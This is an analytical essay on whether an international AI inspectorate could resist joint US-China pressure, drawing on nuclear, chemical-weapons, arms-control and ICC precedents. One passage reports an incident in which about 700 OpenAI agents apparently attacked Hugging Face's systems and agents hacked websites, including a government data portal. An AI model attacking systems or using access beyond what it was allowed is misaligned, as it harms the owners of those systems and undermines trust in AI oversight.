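In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples suggested it had done so at least three times and might be hiding more. American satellite pictures pointed to two sites where waste from the separation might be. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, asked for a special inspection, which the agency can request when ordinary visits cannot resolve a doubt. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, with China and Libya voting against.

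China opposed sanctions and wanted the United States to negotiate with North Korea. After a year of threats, during which North Korea unloaded its reactor and destroyed much of the evidence of its past nuclear activity, the United States also preferred a deal. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring, and the United States promised to arrange two new power reactors and supplies of fuel oil. North Korea did not have to let the IAEA resolve the questions about its past activity until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which was years away. China was not a party to the agreement but supported it.

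The inspectors never got the access they had asked for, because the deal collapsed in late 2002 and North Korea expelled them. But they continued to tell the IAEA's members that they could not verify the original declaration and that North Korea remained in non-compliance. The governments had some reason to accept the delay, since the freeze stopped North Korea from separating plutonium for eight years and so prevented the production of much more than the few kilograms in question.

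With Iran, American and Chinese interests overlapped for longer. Both countries voted on the IAEA's board to report Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and both supported four rounds of UN sanctions by 2010. The agency kept reporting that it had found no diversion of the nuclear material Iran had declared, but that it could not rule out undeclared work. These reports did not give either power a simple finding of guilt to justify the sanctions, if either had wanted one.

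In July 2015, six powers (the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany) agreed to lift most of the sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. They also wanted to close the IAEA's long inquiry into whether Iran had worked on a bomb. On the day of the deal, Iran and the agency signed a "road-map" that gave inspectors until 15 December to produce a final assessment. Iran's supreme leader made closing the inquiry a condition for some of the steps Iran had promised, so leaving it open would have endangered the deal.

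IAEA director general Yukiya Amano delivered the assessment on 2 December, and it contradicted what Iran had been saying for years. The agency concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and some further activities after that. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills, and the agency found no credible signs of any of it after 2009. Amano also reported that the evidence did not support Iran's explanation of a building at the Parchin military site, and that Iran's alterations there had seriously undermined the agency's ability to check.

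On 15 December, the board adopted a resolution drafted by the six powers. In it, the board noted that Iran and the agency had carried out the road-map on schedule and that this closed its consideration of the matter. The board decided to take no further action on Amano's findings, though it did not dispute them or declare Iran innocent.

In both cases the governments did not try to change the inspectors' findings. With Iran, they mainly influenced the consequences, which is a legitimate job for a governing board. With North Korea, they also postponed an inspection, which reduced what the inspectors could find out. These two kinds of pressure are not entirely separate, because a deadline can also affect a finding. Amano's staff had less than five months to resolve questions they had been asking for more than a decade, and asking for another year would have held up a deal between six powers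 and Iran. They could report honestly that some of Iran's answers were unconvincing, but they had little chance to get better ones.

The board could reopen the subject. In 2018 Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive, and the IAEA later found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had not declared. The board's June 2022 demand, which Russia and China opposed, concerned three of those sites. By then the United States had left the deal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) uses that withdrawal to show how much such agreements depend on key nations keeping their commitments.

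The United States and China had good reason to suspect both Iran and North Korea, and when they pressed for something together, it was usually a settlement. In neither case did they ask an inspectorate to accuse an innocent country. The record is therefore reassuring about whether an inspectorate can issue honest reports that governments would rather not dwell on, but it offers almost no evidence about whether one could resist joint pressure to accuse the Gulf laboratory, which has only filed its paperwork late.

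### Syria, before and after the superpowers fell out

Syria is a useful comparison because the same inspectorate, the OPCW, worked there first with joint great-power backing and then without it. The United States' partner was Russia rather than China, and China mostly sided with Russia after the split.

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's main protector, blamed the rebels. A UN team that included OPCW experts confirmed that someone had used sarin, but its mandate did not allow it to say who. On 14 September, the American secretary of state, John Kerry, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced a plan in Geneva for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, declare its weapons within a week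 and give them up by mid-2014.

The OPCW's Executive Council adopted a version of the plan on 27 September, 13 days after the announcement. The Security Council endorsed it unanimously the same night. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention came into force for Syria. Syria faced terms that no member had faced under the ordinary rules, as inspectors could go to any site that another member state identified unless the OPCW's director-general judged the request unwarranted.

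Other governments provided money and equipment as well as votes. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals out of the port of Latakia, with Russian and Chinese warships among their escorts, and the United States neutralised the most dangerous chemicals on board a converted cargo ship. Despite the civil war, all of the roughly 1,300 tonnes that Syria had declared were out of the country by late June 2014. An inspectorate with a staff of a few hundred could not have done this without help from both the United States and Russia.

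But the plan covered only what Syria had declared. The OPCW's staff soon found gaps, including traces of nerve agents that Syria had never mentioned, and set up a team to question the declaration, which Syria amended repeatedly. In 2016 Ahmet Üzümcü, the Turkish diplomat who then led the OPCW, told member states that his staff still could not confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete. Both sponsors of the 2013 plan had reason to call it a success, and Kerry did so in public, yet the staff never certified that Syria had given up everything. American diplomats were by then raising the same doubts, so the staff were not defying both governments. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, its successors promised to help the OPCW find whatever remained of his chemical programme.

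Naming attackers proved harder. The OPCW created a fact-finding mission in 2014 that could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In August 2015, the United States and Russia agreed on a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. Over the next two years, the investigators attributed several attacks to the Syrian government and two to the Islamic State group. On 26 October 2017, they reported that the government was responsible for a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

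Russia, whose air force had been fighting on Assad's side since 2015, rejected those conclusions. On 24 October 2017, two days before the report, it vetoed a renewal of the investigators' mandate. It vetoed two more attempts in November, and the investigation ended. China abstained each time, although in February it had joined Russia in vetoing sanctions on Syria over chemical attacks. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from the nuclear regime, warns that states with vetoes can shield their allies from sanctions in this way. The mandate also shared a weakness with the North Korea panel's, since it would lapse unless Russia agreed to renew it.

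Britain then took the question to the OPCW's full membership, where no state has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and China voted against. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106. Members had removed José Bustani under the same rule in 2002. Later in 2018, Russia and China proposed a group to review the decision, and the members voted that down.

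A new OPCW investigation team began work in 2019, and in April 2020 it blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. In April 2018, the Dutch authorities had caught four Russian intelligence officers with equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. Two former OPCW staff also disputed its 2019 report on an attack in Douma, saying that it left out evidence. An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW found that the two had broken its confidentiality rules, and the director-general stood by the report. Russia has used the dispute in its campaign against the organisation ever since, but the dispute also shows that staff who think a finding is wrong can get their objections heard.

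The comparison is imperfect because the war had also changed. In 2013 Assad feared American air strikes and gave up weapons he could partly do without. By 2017 Russian forces were protecting him and he had much less reason to cooperate. Still, the OPCW got access and equipment through agreement between the United States and Russia, but its authority to name attackers came from a majority vote that overruled Russia. Nobody knows whether 82 states would have voted the same way if Washington had sided with Russia, since many of them were American allies.

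### What joint backing costs

An AI inspectorate backed by both the United States and China could probably get into a third country's data centres quickly. A government that needed American chips and Chinese trade would find it hard to refuse both, and the two powers could supply engineers, testing equipment and intelligence that the inspectorate lacked. They would also choose where it inspected. When the United States and Russia pressed Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, Egypt, Israel and North Korea were also outside it, but nobody put comparable pressure on them. Similarly, a Gulf state might receive inspectors within two weeks of a US-Chinese summit, while a laboratory belonging to an ally of either power went uninspected for years.

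Joint backing can also disappear. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, describes how Russia and China went from supporting pressure on North Korea and Iran to obstructing it. By its account, China began calling for sanctions on North Korea to be relaxed in 2018, and Russia began to retreat on Iran when the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal that year. American and Soviet officials, by contrast, met every six months to discuss proliferation for much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to Bidgood. An inspectorate that had relied on joint backing for access would be vulnerable if the United States and China fell out, and the governments it had inspected under pressure might be slow to help it.

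Credibility restrains the two powers less when they agree, because they may be able to stop a laboratory by withholding chips, without persuading anyone. But Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests they still have a reason to care about it. If inspectors falsely accuse a country that is complying willingly, other willing countries learn that a clean record does not protect them. In the example of 40 countries, five were holding out and the superpowers could coerce at most ten. If a false accusation frightened six more into hiding their work or leaving the agreement, there would be 11 holdouts, one more than the superpowers could coerce.

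That restraint depends on how many countries could break the rules. Dozens could build a nuclear weapon, but far fewer have enough chips to train a frontier model. If only eight third countries could do it, the two powers could coerce all eight and would have little need for an inspectorate that any of them believed. If training became cheap enough for 40 countries to try it, the two powers would need willing cooperation again, but they might already have ruined the inspectorate's reputation by using it against the first eight.

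## What if the two powers agree to overlook each other's violations?

If the United States and China agreed to overlook each other's violations, they would be asking the inspectorate to ignore violations in the countries where companies build most frontier AI. No accused government would be there to protest, as a third country under joint pressure could. The request would also be small, since the director might only have to leave two paragraphs out of the annual report.

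Other countries would still lose something. They would have let inspectors in on the understanding that the rules applied to everyone, and they would be exposed to whatever the hidden systems did. But they could complain only if they found out about the violations.

No two great powers are known to have asked an inspectorate to hide violations by both of them, though a successful attempt might have stayed secret. Each precedent below resembles part of the problem.

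### The nuclear powers' exemption

The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly exempts the strongest states from mandatory inspections. The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only by voluntary offer, and the IAEA applies them in only some of the facilities offered. According to the Japanese disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, the facilities under safeguards in 2022 included one storage facility in the United States, and a power reactor and an enrichment plant in China, and the agency does not publish how many inspections it carries out in the five states.

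The American offer was meant to reassure other countries, not to catch American violations. The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* explains that Washington wanted to show that inspection would not put anyone at a commercial disadvantage through extra costs or lost trade secrets. It calls the offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan.

In its statement for 2022, the IAEA (2023) reported on declared nuclear material in "selected facilities" in the five states and found nothing wrong. The finding was proper, but it did not cover those states' thousands of warheads. An AI inspectorate could likewise report no undeclared training in the data centres it had visited, while the largest runs took place in military data centres outside the agreement. It would easily pass the third and fourth tests, because governments that write an exemption into the rules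 don't need to pressure the inspectors.

One advantage of an open exemption over a secret deal is that other countries can see it and decide whether to accept it. India, for example, has always refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely because it considers the treaty's division between recognized nuclear-weapon states and all other countries discriminatory.

### Soviet pilots in Korea

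Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018) argues that rival powers sometimes keep each other's secrets to stop a war from spreading. Winter-Levy's review of the book, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019), describes an example from the Korean War. American intelligence agencies concluded that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved in the fighting and that Soviet pilots were flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. The Soviet Union hid this, and the United States helped to hide it even though it had good reason to embarrass Moscow.

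The pilots fought for two years. According to another review, Arbitter (2020) in *Book Review*, their part in the war came out in the early 1990s through interviews with them and access to Soviet archives. American documents then showed that officials in Washington had known about it and had tried to keep it secret.

Carson, who had already written about the case in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), thinks both governments feared escalation. If American voters had learned that Soviet airmen were killing Americans, the president would have faced heavy pressure to hit back at a country with nuclear weapons. Moscow's secrecy was also a sign to Washington that the Soviet Union wanted to keep the war limited. Carson calls this collusion, but he mostly means a tacit understanding rather than a bargain.

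Winter-Levy stresses the difference between knowing something and acknowledging it. This difference helps explain why a government might want to suppress a finding even when it already knew the facts. American intelligence might know about an undeclared training run in Guizhou, but once an inspectorate announced it, Congress would demand sanctions, perhaps a week before a summit that mattered to the president. He might prefer that the inspectorate say nothing, even if no American company had broken the rules.

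That motive is not always bad, since silence over Korea may have helped prevent a much larger war. But the Soviet pilots were not breaking an inspection agreement, and third countries were arguably safer not knowing about them. Secrecy about an undeclared AI system adds to the danger, because nobody outside can check how the developer is handling it.

### Private complaints about arms control

The test ban treaty of 1963 is a closer match, because both superpowers may have been breaking the same agreement. It allowed underground nuclear tests only if they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), a research group in Washington, show that American and Soviet tests sometimes released gases and particles that crossed borders. A "gentlemen's agreement" spared both governments public criticism over these possible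 breaches. The treaty had no inspectorate, so the two governments did not need inspectors to stay quiet too.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, together known as SALT I. They relied mainly on satellites to check on each other, and set up a Standing Consultative Commission to deal with complaints. One American and one Soviet commissioner, with their deputies and advisers, met in Geneva at least twice a year. The commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. The best account of its work is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a secret hearing with two of the American commissioners.

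By then the United States had raised eight complaints and the Soviet Union six. Several led to a change in behaviour. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that a Soviet air-defence radar was tracking ballistic missiles, which could have been a first step towards a forbidden missile defence. The Soviet Union denied it, but the activity stopped shortly after the Americans raised it. The Soviet Union in turn objected to the large shelters that American crews put over missile silos during building work, because satellites could not see through them. The United States insisted that the shelters only protected against the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

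The commissioners gave much of the credit to privacy. Sidney Graybeal, who represented the United States until 1976, said privacy let the two sides clear up doubtful cases before outsiders decided the agreements were falling apart. His successor, Robert Buchheim, said Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but did not take such language well in public.

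The same privacy hid an actual violation for a while. When a new Soviet missile submarine went to sea, the Soviet Union had to dismantle a matching number of old land-based launchers within four months. In early 1976 it missed the deadline for 41 of them. It admitted this before Washington could complain, promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more such submarines on sea trials until it had. Graybeal called it the only clear violation he knew of. He and a CIA official told the senators they did not believe the Soviet Union had ever had too many working launchers.

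The American government published an account of its compliance disputes in February 1978, and the Soviet side objected the next month. In September 1979, the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson claimed that the Soviet Union had lied about meeting the June deadline and had finished in October. The State Department maintained that the Soviets had met it. Despite the published account, outsiders could not tell who was right, because the detailed dismantling rules were still secret at Moscow's request.

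The commission looks more like private enforcement than mutual silence, because each side did complain about the other. But it could have drifted into mutual silence without outsiders noticing. Graybeal thought the Soviet side raised some complaints mainly to keep the score even, and he warned against making the settlement of one complaint depend on the settlement of another. Two governments that ignored his advice could have agreed that one would drop a complaint about a radar if the other dropped one about a silo. He and Buchheim were also describing their own work to senators deciding whether to approve a second treaty that relied on the same commission.

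The privacy lasted only as long as both governments wanted it. Ronald Reagan's administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of a pattern of violations while still discussing them in the commission, as the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that the commission had failed to deter serious violations, such as a missile-tracking radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet government conceded in 1989 that the radar broke the missile defence treaty, six years after American satellites found it.

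The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September has the same basic form, since each government would report incidents only to the other. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that would also agree on definitions of incidents and exchange information routinely. Such a dialogue could settle some disputes faster than an inspectorate would. But if an inspectorate also existed, the two governments might settle a violation between themselves and then tell the inspectors that the matter was closed.

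### When silence would pay

A simple repeated game with invented payoffs illustrates when two powers would keep such a deal. Each power gains g a year from its own hidden violation and loses h a year from the other's, so if both stay silent, each nets g − h a year. A power that exposes its rival gets g once, because the rival's violation ends immediately while its own continues until the rival retaliates. After that, both get nothing.

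Whether each power stays silent or exposes the other depends on how much it cares about the future. If it values each year at w times the year before, permanent silence is worth (g − h) / (1 − w). That is at least g, the reward for exposure, when w is at least h/g.

With g = 3 and h = 2, silence gives each power 1 a year, and the deal holds if w is at least 0.67. A government with w = 0.8 values permanent silence at 5 and exposure at 3, so it stays silent. If h rises to 2.7, silence gives only 0.3 a year, and the deal holds only if w is at least 0.9. The same government now values silence at 1.5, less than the 3 it gets from exposure, so it exposes its rival. Once h exceeds 3, each year of silence is a loss, and the deal fails however patient the two governments are.

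In AI, g would be large if an illegal training run gave a country a military or commercial lead over everyone who obeyed the limit. It would be smaller if developers could get similar results within the limit, or if the run might endanger the country that hosted it. If the two powers cared mostly about their relative position, as Mearsheimer would expect, a Chinese run would hurt the United States about as much as an American run would help it, so the loss h would be close to g. Fear of accidents would raise h further, since a system that escaped from a Chinese data centre could damage American networks.

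The values of g and h would differ between the two powers. The United States has several times as much computing power as China, so if both ignored the limit completely, China might lose more from the American violation than it gained from its own. It would then have reason to expose the Americans unless they held back or offered something in return, such as better chips. Both governments might also care less about the future than the example assumes. A president in his last year of office may not value another ten years of silence, and a government that expects one training run to decide the race has little reason to protect a deal afterwards.

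The game doesn't let the powers complain privately, as the Soviet-American commission did. If a power can get its rival to scale back a violation without exposing it, its own h falls and silence becomes easier to sustain. The game also assumes that each power knows what the other is doing and can prove it, which may be its least realistic part.

### What could break it

Outsiders can undermine the deal even before they reveal anything, because the chance that they will expose both violations next year reduces what each government gains by staying silent. In the example with h = 2 and a weight of 0.8, each government does better by speaking first once that chance is more than one in six a year.

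A change of government might also end the silence. Reagan had not negotiated SALT I and had campaigned against its successor, so publicising Soviet violations was politically easier for him than it would have been for the presidents who had signed the agreements. A future American president could expose a deal with Beijing and blame a predecessor for it. China changes leaders much less often, and its next leader would probably find it harder to disown the last one.

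Company staff could also expose the deal, because a large training run needs many engineers and any of them might talk. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm amodo argues that technical checks on AI should be combined with intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and audits. The firm builds such checks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its advice is sensible. However, whistleblowers would have the least protection if the government itself had ordered the run, because revealing it could be a serious crime in either country.

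Disclosure would also be uneven. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60 per cent of the American firms, but none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks. These reports were voluntary, and no company is likely to volunteer that it broke a treaty. Still, an American violation seems much more likely to leak than a Chinese one. Such a leak might end the mutual silence, because Washington would then have nothing left to hide and a strong reason to expose China's violation.

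Some incidents become public because they affect somebody else's computers. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI did not find until four days later that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In August METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation, which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

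OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A foreign government whose systems have been attacked has no obvious reason to stay quiet to protect an arrangement between Washington and Beijing. News of the Hugging Face attack also reached China, where an analysis from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited the attack as a reason for the two countries to keep talking.

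These disclosures are encouraging, but they would not have revealed a breach of a training limit, because they covered what the agents had done and not how many chips had trained them. An illegal training run that stays inside its data centre has no outside victim to report it, and independent evaluators usually depend on the developer for access to its records. Both disclosures also concerned an American company.

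An incident might even make the two governments more secretive. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times, warns that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Officials who feared escalation might decide not to tell the public, as their predecessors did in Korea.

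### What the two governments may not know

American intelligence could estimate how many Soviet aircraft were flying during the Korean War, and satellites could photograph missile silos under SALT I. But neither government can be sure of learning what its own companies are doing with AI, let alone what the other's are doing.

Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin wrote in a 2026 commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that no federal law or regulation requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. A presidential task force is working on reporting arrangements,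 but it is not a regulator. The main federal centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

China's government has far more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin describe that power as scattered among the internet regulator, the industry, science and planning ministries, and other agencies. Some of these agencies lack the technical skill to assess an advanced model. Many of the best-qualified experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's strongest models or read its internal logs. Officials have visited laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models, but this falls far short of knowing about every training run.

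Governments cannot agree to overlook violations they have not discovered. This makes a deliberate deal less likely, but it doesn't make a report of no violations more trustworthy. If a company hid a training run from its own government and the inspectors also missed it, the annual report would look the same as if the two governments had agreed to stay silent.

An inspectorate with good access might be the first to find such a run. The host government could then learn from the inspectors' draft report that one of its own companies had committed a violation, and only then start looking for something to offer its rival. It would have less time to strike a bargain if the inspectors sent their findings to every member state at once than if they consulted Washington and Beijing first.

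## Could other countries and the public keep the inspectorate standing?

On 3 October 1960, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the UN General Assembly that the secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, should resign. The UN had troops in the newly independent Congo, and Khrushchev accused Hammarskjöld of using them to help the old colonial powers. He wanted a committee of three to take over, one each from the East, the West and the neutral states, according to the introduction to *Svarstal till Nikita Chrusjtjov* (1960), a Swedish edition of Hammarskjöld's reply.

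Hammarskjöld answered that afternoon that it was "all the others", not the big powers, who needed the UN for their protection. He would serve out his term for as long as those other countries wanted him, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *883rd Plenary Meeting* (1960). He also thought resigning would make things worse, because the Soviet Union would refuse to elect a successor and insist on an arrangement that left the UN without an effective leader.

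Hammarskjöld kept his job until he died in a plane crash the following September, and the UN never adopted the committee of three. But the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for the Congo operation, and the UN ran short of money for years. The United States mostly supported Hammarskjöld in the dispute, so his case doesn't show how much the smaller states could have helped him against both superpowers.

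Other countries could at least fund an AI inspectorate. If the United States and China stopped contributing to a body funded on the UN's scale, everyone else would have to pay about 72 per cent more to fill the gap. Finance ministries would object strongly, but an inspectorate might cost a few hundred million dollars a year, which Japan and the European Union could afford between them. Smaller states could also outvote the two powers on a governing board without vetoes. But they would find it hard to run inspections without the two powers' cooperation, because their money and votes would not get inspectors into data centres in Texas or Guizhou. Even the nuclear test ban organisation, which works although neither power has ratified its treaty, relies on both to host monitoring stations and help pay for them.

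### The International Criminal Court under sanctions

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is the best current test of how far other countries will go to protect an institution that great powers attack. It tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. The United States, China and Russia are not among its 125 member states, but the court can charge citizens of non-members over crimes committed on a member's territory. It issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin in 2023, over the removal of children from Ukraine, and for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2024, over the war in Gaza. A court does more than an inspectorate, but both reach conclusions about powerful people and rely on governments to act on them.

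Donald Trump ordered sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in February 2025, starting with its prosecutor, Karim Khan. AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the sanctions covered 13 current and former officials: nine of the 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, Khan and a senior trial lawyer. Some of the sanctions followed particular rulings. On 15 December 2025 the appeals judges ruled against Israel on a procedural point, and three days later the United States sanctioned two of them. On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," according to Ynetnews' *'History will judge'*.

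Russia has used its criminal law. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Khan and eight current or former judges in their absence to between three and a half and 15 years in prison, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Jails ICC Judges, Prosecutor in Absentia Over Putin Arrest Warrant* (2025). In October 2026 Russia asked the Netherlands to arrest and extradite all nine, according to Fakti.bg's *Illegal persecution of Russian citizens!* Khan and the court's president, Tomoko Akane, are on both countries' lists.

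There is no public evidence that Washington and Moscow planned these measures together, and they began with different grievances. By late 2026, though, both were lobbying some members hard to leave the court, diplomats said, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping jointly declared that the ICC and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction", according to the text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Putin said afterwards that the declaration bound nobody, and the court has no publicly listed investigation of China's government, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit With Vladimir Putin*. As far as anyone knows, China has done nothing to the court beyond endorsing that sentence. The case comes close to joint pressure by two great powers, but they are the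 United States and Russia rather than the United States and China.

The US sanctions on the International Criminal Court work mainly by frightening companies. AP reported that Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge on the court, lost the use of her credit cards and that Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. In case the sanctions get worse, the court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid staff part of their 2026 salaries in advance, according to Infokava. A project to provide medical care for victims is more than a year late because a partner organisation pulled out.

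Sanctions on the whole court go much further than sanctions on its officials. They freeze any of its property that American companies hold and forbid Americans to supply it with money, goods or services, as National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains. But the US Treasury issued temporary licences, and the broadest lets most ordinary dealings continue until 7 April 2027. Rubio said this would give member states time to propose a solution, whereas Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls it an ultimatum.

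### What the court's members did

Other governments first offered the International Criminal Court declarations of support. In February 2025, 79 countries backed it in a joint statement, which Italy and Hungary did not sign, according to LB.ua's *Група з 79 країн висловила підтримку Міжнародному кримінальному суду* (2025). In all, more than a third of the court's members did not sign. When the United States sanctioned the whole court, Italy did join seven other governments, including Germany, Japan and Britain, in a statement supporting it.

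Practical help has been more limited. Japan, the largest national contributor, promised to pay its 2027 dues early, which Akane said would cover nearly two months of the court's spending, according to UA.News' *ICC president to seek support after US sanctions*. The members also moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague. Their organising committee feared that sanctions and visa restrictions would keep some participants out, Libnanews' *CPI* reported.

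Banking is harder to solve, because even a European bank with no American branches usually needs access to dollars. Diplomats have discussed having the European Central Bank handle the court's money, and hope for an answer by mid-February. In Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump*, campaigners point out that the central bank's statute allows it to serve international organisations. They also want the EU to activate its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. The EU had not done so by late November. The law's record is not encouraging. The EU extended it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway. A company that fears losing the American market may prefer to risk a European fine.

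Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Nauru and Tajikistan decided within the past year to withdraw from the International Criminal Court, although Human Rights Watch cautions that American pressure does not explain all of these decisions. Tajikistan gave notice after failing for the second time to arrest Putin during a visit.

The court has nevertheless kept working. The trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, opened on 30 November, and the warrants for Putin and Netanyahu, which angered Moscow and Washington, still stand. In July 2026 the members removed Khan, the prosecutor who had sought the warrants, for serious misconduct after allegations of sexual harassment, which he denies. Governments that want to defend an institution also have to discipline its staff, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether they are enforcing standards or giving in to pressure.

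A change in the court's powers would be a more serious concession. Washington wants it to try only citizens of member states. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026), a Reuters report carried by bdnews24, found no concrete plan to amend the court's founding treaty and little support for blanket immunity. But several diplomats privately thought members could clarify the court's power over sitting leaders of non-member states, and one described an idea to exempt soldiers on international missions. An amendment needs approval from two-thirds of the members, followed by ratification. According to Infokava, the news site JusticeInfo estimates that the earliest a vote could come is December 2027.

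As of early December 2026, the court is open, its judges have not withdrawn the disputed warrants, and its members are still meeting. But the broadest American licence expires in four months. The members have protected the court from sanctions that have not yet fully taken effect, so it is too early to say whether they can keep it open.

An AI inspectorate would start in a weaker position than the ICC, which never received dues from the United States or China and can try Duterte without either country's help. The inspectorate would lose about two-fifths of its income and access to most of the sites it was supposed to visit. It would also probably depend on American chips and cloud services to repeat safety tests, and these are harder to replace than office software. Its founders could reduce some of these risks before any dispute began by putting its headquarters outside both countries, keeping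 a year's money at a central bank and buying its own computers. Commercial banks would be much more wary of taking it on as a customer after sanctions were imposed.

### Flights and ships

In two disputes over carbon charges, the United States and China ended up on the same side and other countries gave way. Both disputes show what happens when companies and smaller governments bear the burden of resisting, though neither involved an inspectorate.

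From January 2012 the European Union required airlines to hand in emissions permits for every flight to or from its airports, including flights from Beijing and Chicago. American airlines had challenged the law, but the EU's highest court upheld it in December 2011. Most of the permits were free, so the law added no more than a few euros to most tickets. But in February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without government permission, and Airbus complained that Chinese orders for its aircraft were being held up. Congress worked on a law to let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply, and Barack Obama signed it that November. India and Russia also objected.

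On 12 November 2012 the European Commission proposed suspending the charge on flights between Europe and the rest of the world for a year. It said it wanted to give the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, time to agree a worldwide scheme. The EU made the suspension law the following April, in Decision 377/2013, and has extended it several times since. ICAO adopted a scheme in 2016, but it only requires airlines to offset some of the growth in their emissions.

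The European law was already in force, a court had approved it, and the EU's member states had the economic weight to defend it. They still gave way, partly because the retaliation threatened one very large European manufacturer, which then lobbied its own governments. Support for an AI inspectorate might weaken in the same way if Beijing delayed orders from a German carmaker whenever Germany defended a finding.

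The second dispute took place at the International Maritime Organization in London. In April 2025 its environment committee voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan to charge ships for emissions above set limits. Adopting the plan required a two-thirds majority in a further vote in October. Four days before the October meeting opened, three members of Trump's cabinet threatened port fees, visa restrictions for ships' crews and sanctions on officials against countries that supported the plan.

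On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority, and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. According to press accounts, China voted for the delay, although it had voted for the plan in April. China had its own doubts about the design of the charge, and there is no public evidence that it was acting for Washington. Still, the plan's supporters had lost the backing of both powers. Abstentions helped to decide the result, as they had in the vote that removed José Bustani from the chemical weapons organisation. If nine of the abstaining states had voted against the delay, it would have failed.

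The ICC's opponents would need a two-thirds majority to narrow its powers, while opponents of the shipping charge needed only a simple majority to stop it from starting. This difference is one reason the court's members may look braver than they are. It can't explain Europe's retreat on aviation, because no international vote forced that retreat.

### What middle powers want for AI

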